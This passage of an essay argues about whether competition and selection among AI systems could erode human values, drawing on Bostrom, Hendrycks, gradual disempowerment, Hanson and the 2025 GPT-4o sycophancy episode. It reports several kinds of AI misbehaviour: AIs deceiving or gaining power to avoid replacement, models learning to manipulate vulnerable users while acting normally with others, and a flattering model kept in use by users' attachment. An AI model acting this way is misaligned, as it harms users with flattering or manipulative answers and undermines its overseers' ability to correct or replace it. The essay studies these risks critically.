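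Hanson's point about lineages is a prediction, and probably a good one, but it doesn't give Mowshowitz a reason to change sides. A man who learns that people loyal to their friends earn less than people loyal to nobody may still think his friendships are worth the lost income. If he cares about friendship, he now has a reason to look for an arrangement that lets loyal people get by.

### What competition removes

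Several kinds of cave fish are blind, although their ancestors could see. Eyes use energy but don't help fish find food in the dark, so fish with smaller eyes did at least as well as the others, and over many generations the eyes disappeared. The philosopher Nick Bostrom feared that most of what makes life worth living could disappear in a similar way. His paper "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) describes two ways this could happen.

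One scenario begins with people who copy their minds into computers. A copied mind that is slow at arithmetic can buy a module that does it better. Firms then sell modules for language, planning and judging other people that outperform the mind's own abilities. Each purchase makes the buyer more productive, and those who refuse fall behind. Eventually the modules may do all the work, with nobody left who is conscious of doing it. The economy could then be richer and more complex than any before it, but contain no one who benefits from it.

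In Bostrom's other scenario, minds remain but lose their pleasures. He suggested that people evolved to dance, joke and make art partly to show others how healthy or clever they were. These activities take time, so if minds could prove their quality more easily, for example by letting an auditor inspect them, a mind that worked all day would outcompete one that also danced. Bostrom didn't claim that either scenario was likely. He used them to show that evolution needn't lead to good outcomes just because it once produced us.

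Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the theory to AI in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), when AI systems mostly answered questions and seldom carried out long tasks by themselves. He argued that selection will act on AI systems because they vary, later ones keep features of earlier ones, and some spread more than others. Companies and armies under pressure from rivals would hand more and more decisions to AI systems. The systems that spread best might be those that deceived people or gained power, because such behaviour can help a system avoid replacement.

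A reader replied to Hanson by quoting *The Selfish Machine*, an essay in which the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that selection needn't produce selfishness. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in how many pups they leave, but breeders decide which dogs mate, and most dogs are friendly. Boudry judges domestication by who controls reproduction. By that test, AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release.

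This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that selection by itself makes AI systems ruthless. It also shows how selection could become dangerous. If a breeder must sell faster dogs than his neighbour or go bankrupt, he still chooses which dogs mate, but competition largely determines his choice. Hendrycks was worried about AI developers in that position.

Hanson thinks that competition leaves more room for play and variety than Bostrom's scenarios suggest. Mowshowitz argued in their debate that people have some slack, meaning time and resources they needn't spend on getting ahead, and that stronger pressure makes things more alike. Hanson replied that play is partly a way to explore, so competitive creatures need it too. He added that someone who knew only the basic facts of sunlight and nutrients would not have predicted millions of species, and might have expected a single best organism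 to cover the sea. Mowshowitz pointed out that variety falls sharply where humans apply pressure, as on farmland, and Hanson answered that this is because human needs are simple.

The diversity of life counts against the fear of uniformity, but it counts less against the fear that what we value will vanish, because varied forms of life can lack what we value. Many species are parasites, and evolution has reduced some of them to little more than a mouth and reproductive organs. An economy of AI systems could likewise be highly varied and contain no joy. Hanson's point about play has a similar limit. Competition would keep the exploring that play accomplishes, but it would keep the fun only if fun were the most efficient way to get creatures to explore.

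### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four co-authors describe how people could lose control without any AI system rebelling. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they have depended on people to work, pay taxes, fight, vote and pass on ideas. A government that starves its workers soon has less revenue. If AI systems do the work, the government loses much less revenue by neglecting people, and governments or firms that neglect them may outcompete those that don't. Losses in one area can also spread to others. People who no longer earn anything have less influence over politics, and a state that needs them less has less reason to protect their incomes.

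Duvenaud has since stated this bluntly. In Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, people turn from essential producers into "meddlesome parasites" on an economy run by machines. He regards liberal democracy as a historical aberration that arose because states needed educated and free citizens to compete. He estimates a 70 to 80 per cent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. That estimate is a personal judgement, and the argument about incentives doesn't depend on it.

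The argument depends on how much of their good treatment people owe to being useful. States also look after citizens who produce very little, including the very old and the severely disabled, partly because other citizens insist on it. But those other citizens have had power because the state needed them, and nobody has seen how a state treats people when it needs hardly any of them.

Hanson says in his Info-Tech interview that workers could kill all the retired people and take their property. He doubts that affection prevents this, since most workers don't care about most retired people. He thinks a better explanation is that everyone relies on the same laws, and once a majority has robbed one group, each of its members has to wonder who is next. If AI systems shared courts, markets and governments with people, they would have the same reason to leave human property alone. He therefore advises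 people to own a wide range of assets and to keep AI systems inside human institutions.

This is one of his better arguments, because it doesn't depend on AI systems being kind. It fails if the majority can single out its victims so clearly that nobody else feels threatened. Colonial courts often strictly upheld settlers' property rights while letting settlers take land from the people already there, and few settlers worried that they would be next. Humans might be just as easy to tell apart from AI systems.

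"Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies" (Kulveit, 2026) argues that a belief tends to lose its carriers if it ruins the people who hold it, as the belief behind the Xhosa cattle-killing did. This limits how harmful a culture can become to people, but ideas that AI systems carried and passed to each other could spread no matter how badly people fared.

The limit is already loose, as the spread of the small-family norm shows. But that norm can still spread only through living people, who can notice that they are lonely or poor and change their minds. An idea that spread only among machines would not depend on anyone's consent or survival, so Kulveit's worry adds to Hanson's. Both fear a culture that selection no longer constrains. Hanson wants selection to restore adaptiveness, whereas Kulveit points out that selection kept culture tolerable for humans only while humans carried it.

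### Whether values and competition can come apart

All these fears assume that caring about something puts a competitor at a disadvantage. How large a disadvantage can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose two lineages of AI systems start out equal. One reinvests all its gains and doubles in size each period. The other spends 5 per cent of its gains on music, so it grows by a factor of 1.95. After $n$ periods, the size of the musical lineage relative to its rival is

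$$\left(\frac{1.95}{2}\right)^n = 0.975^n$$

After thirty periods the musical lineage has about 32 per cent of the total, and after a hundred about 7 per cent. A feeling that increased the resources needed to run a mind by a similar amount would have the same effect. In relative terms, love of music is severely maladaptive. Yet after thirty periods the musical lineage is also about five hundred million times its original size, and it has had music throughout. Its shrinking share matters little if there is plenty of room to grow and nobody attacks, but it matters a great deal if the lineages are competing for a fixed supply of energy or the larger can seize what the smaller owns.

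Researcher Carl Shulman's 2012 essay "Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading" suggests a way to avoid the loss. A lineage that values music can postpone making any and reinvest everything while there is still territory to claim. It keeps pace with its rival, ends up with half the territory, and then starts to play music. Because the two lineages behave alike during the race, selection does not favour either one. On this view, competition favours patience but leaves patient creatures free to value almost anything.

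Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, proposed something related in "Decoupling deliberation from competition" (2021). People need time to think, argue and grow wiser about what they want, but competition continues in the meantime. If AI systems could reliably look after people's interests, people could take that time without falling behind. The AI systems would act like trustees who manage a child's money until she is old enough to decide how to use it.

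Both proposals work only under demanding conditions. The patient lineage must want music just as much after a hundred periods without it, but a lineage that only expands for that long could easily come to value survival for itself, as the choir trustees did. The race must also end, because if rivals can still attack once the territory is full, the lineage that puts into defence what the other puts into music keeps its advantage. Even if these conditions hold, patience doesn't help anyone alive during the race. Christiano's trustees must be honest, and people must be able to tell that they are.

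Even so, the argument shows that "competition will destroy everything we value" is too strong. Whether competition destroys a value depends on whether that value has to be expressed continually to exist. People can save money for a future concert, but they can't put off a friendship or a childhood in the same way, because they have these goods by living them, as the Shakers had their way of life.

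Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton" could keep evolution on an acceptable course in the long run. A singleton is a single highest authority, such as a world government or a set of rules strong enough to bind everyone. It could tax lineages that gave up everything for growth and protect those that didn't. Hanson told Info-Tech that his biggest worry about the future is something close to this, a world system competent enough to enforce rules that stop civilisation from expanding. Mowshowitz, who broadly shares the worry, said he would accept global governance anyway to avoid a disaster with AI.

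People can argue for control without yet knowing what the best values are. One commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* hoped that people might learn to judge in advance which changes in values would be good, and thought this worth more than ten of the next billion years. Hanson doubts that people learn very much by thinking without trying. That doubt is reasonable for most technology, but trying is a poor way to learn about a change that leaves nobody able to object.

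An essay by Forethought, a research organisation, argues for handing decisions to AI systems for reasons unrelated to fitness. It favours systems that reflect carefully on philosophy, because it considers them more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to commit moral horrors. Competition would select the systems that win, whether or not their moral answers are right. Unless thoughtful systems also happen to win, the handover Forethought wants would need protection from selection.

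### Selection by user approval

Selection has already gone wrong on a small scale. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was very sycophantic. Users posted replies in which it praised absurd business plans and encouraged people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

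The company explained what had happened in two public statements. To improve a model, OpenAI trains it to produce answers that score well on several signals. For this update it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that this had weakened another signal that had been limiting flattery. Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the model scored well on standard tests, users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

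This can happen without anyone wanting a worse product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of a hundred answers a frank version gives good advice in 90 and pleases the user in 70, while a flattering version gives good advice in 80 and pleases the user in 75. A firm that keeps the more popular version loses ten good answers in every hundred. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance between approval and good advice is negative, so selection for approval makes the advice worse.

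Experiments suggest that the negative covariance is common when people ask about themselves. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that eleven leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. They then had people discuss a personal conflict with either a flattering model or a franker one. People who talked to the flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. In experiments with more than 3,000 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues found the same year that flattering chatbots made people's political views more extreme. People also enjoyed these chatbots more and considered them unbiased.

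Selection can also produce models that target people who are susceptible to flattery. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, and some of the models learned to manipulate users who rewarded manipulation. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models could learn to single them out and behave normally with everyone else, so an average score would hardly have shown the problem.

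Boudry's comparison with dogs fits these cases well, but it is less comforting than he intended. GPT-4o was thoroughly domesticated, in that people chose everything about it. Breeders also chose the pug's flat face, which many buyers find charming and which leaves many pugs struggling to breathe. Control over reproduction ensures that a breed has the traits its buyers reward, which aren't always the ones they would want if they knew more.

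The attachment that flattery creates can then protect a product from being withdrawn. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, many users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Under a fitness standard, those protests would count in GPT-4o's favour because they helped to keep it running. But they should count in its favour only if its users were better off with it, and that probably varied a good deal from one user to another.

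OpenAI could reverse the April update in days because it controlled which version ran, and because its staff and many users recognised flattery as a fault even in answers people liked. Neither condition comes from selection. A company with a closer rival might have kept the popular version, and if AI systems had rated the answers instead of people, perhaps nobody would have complained.
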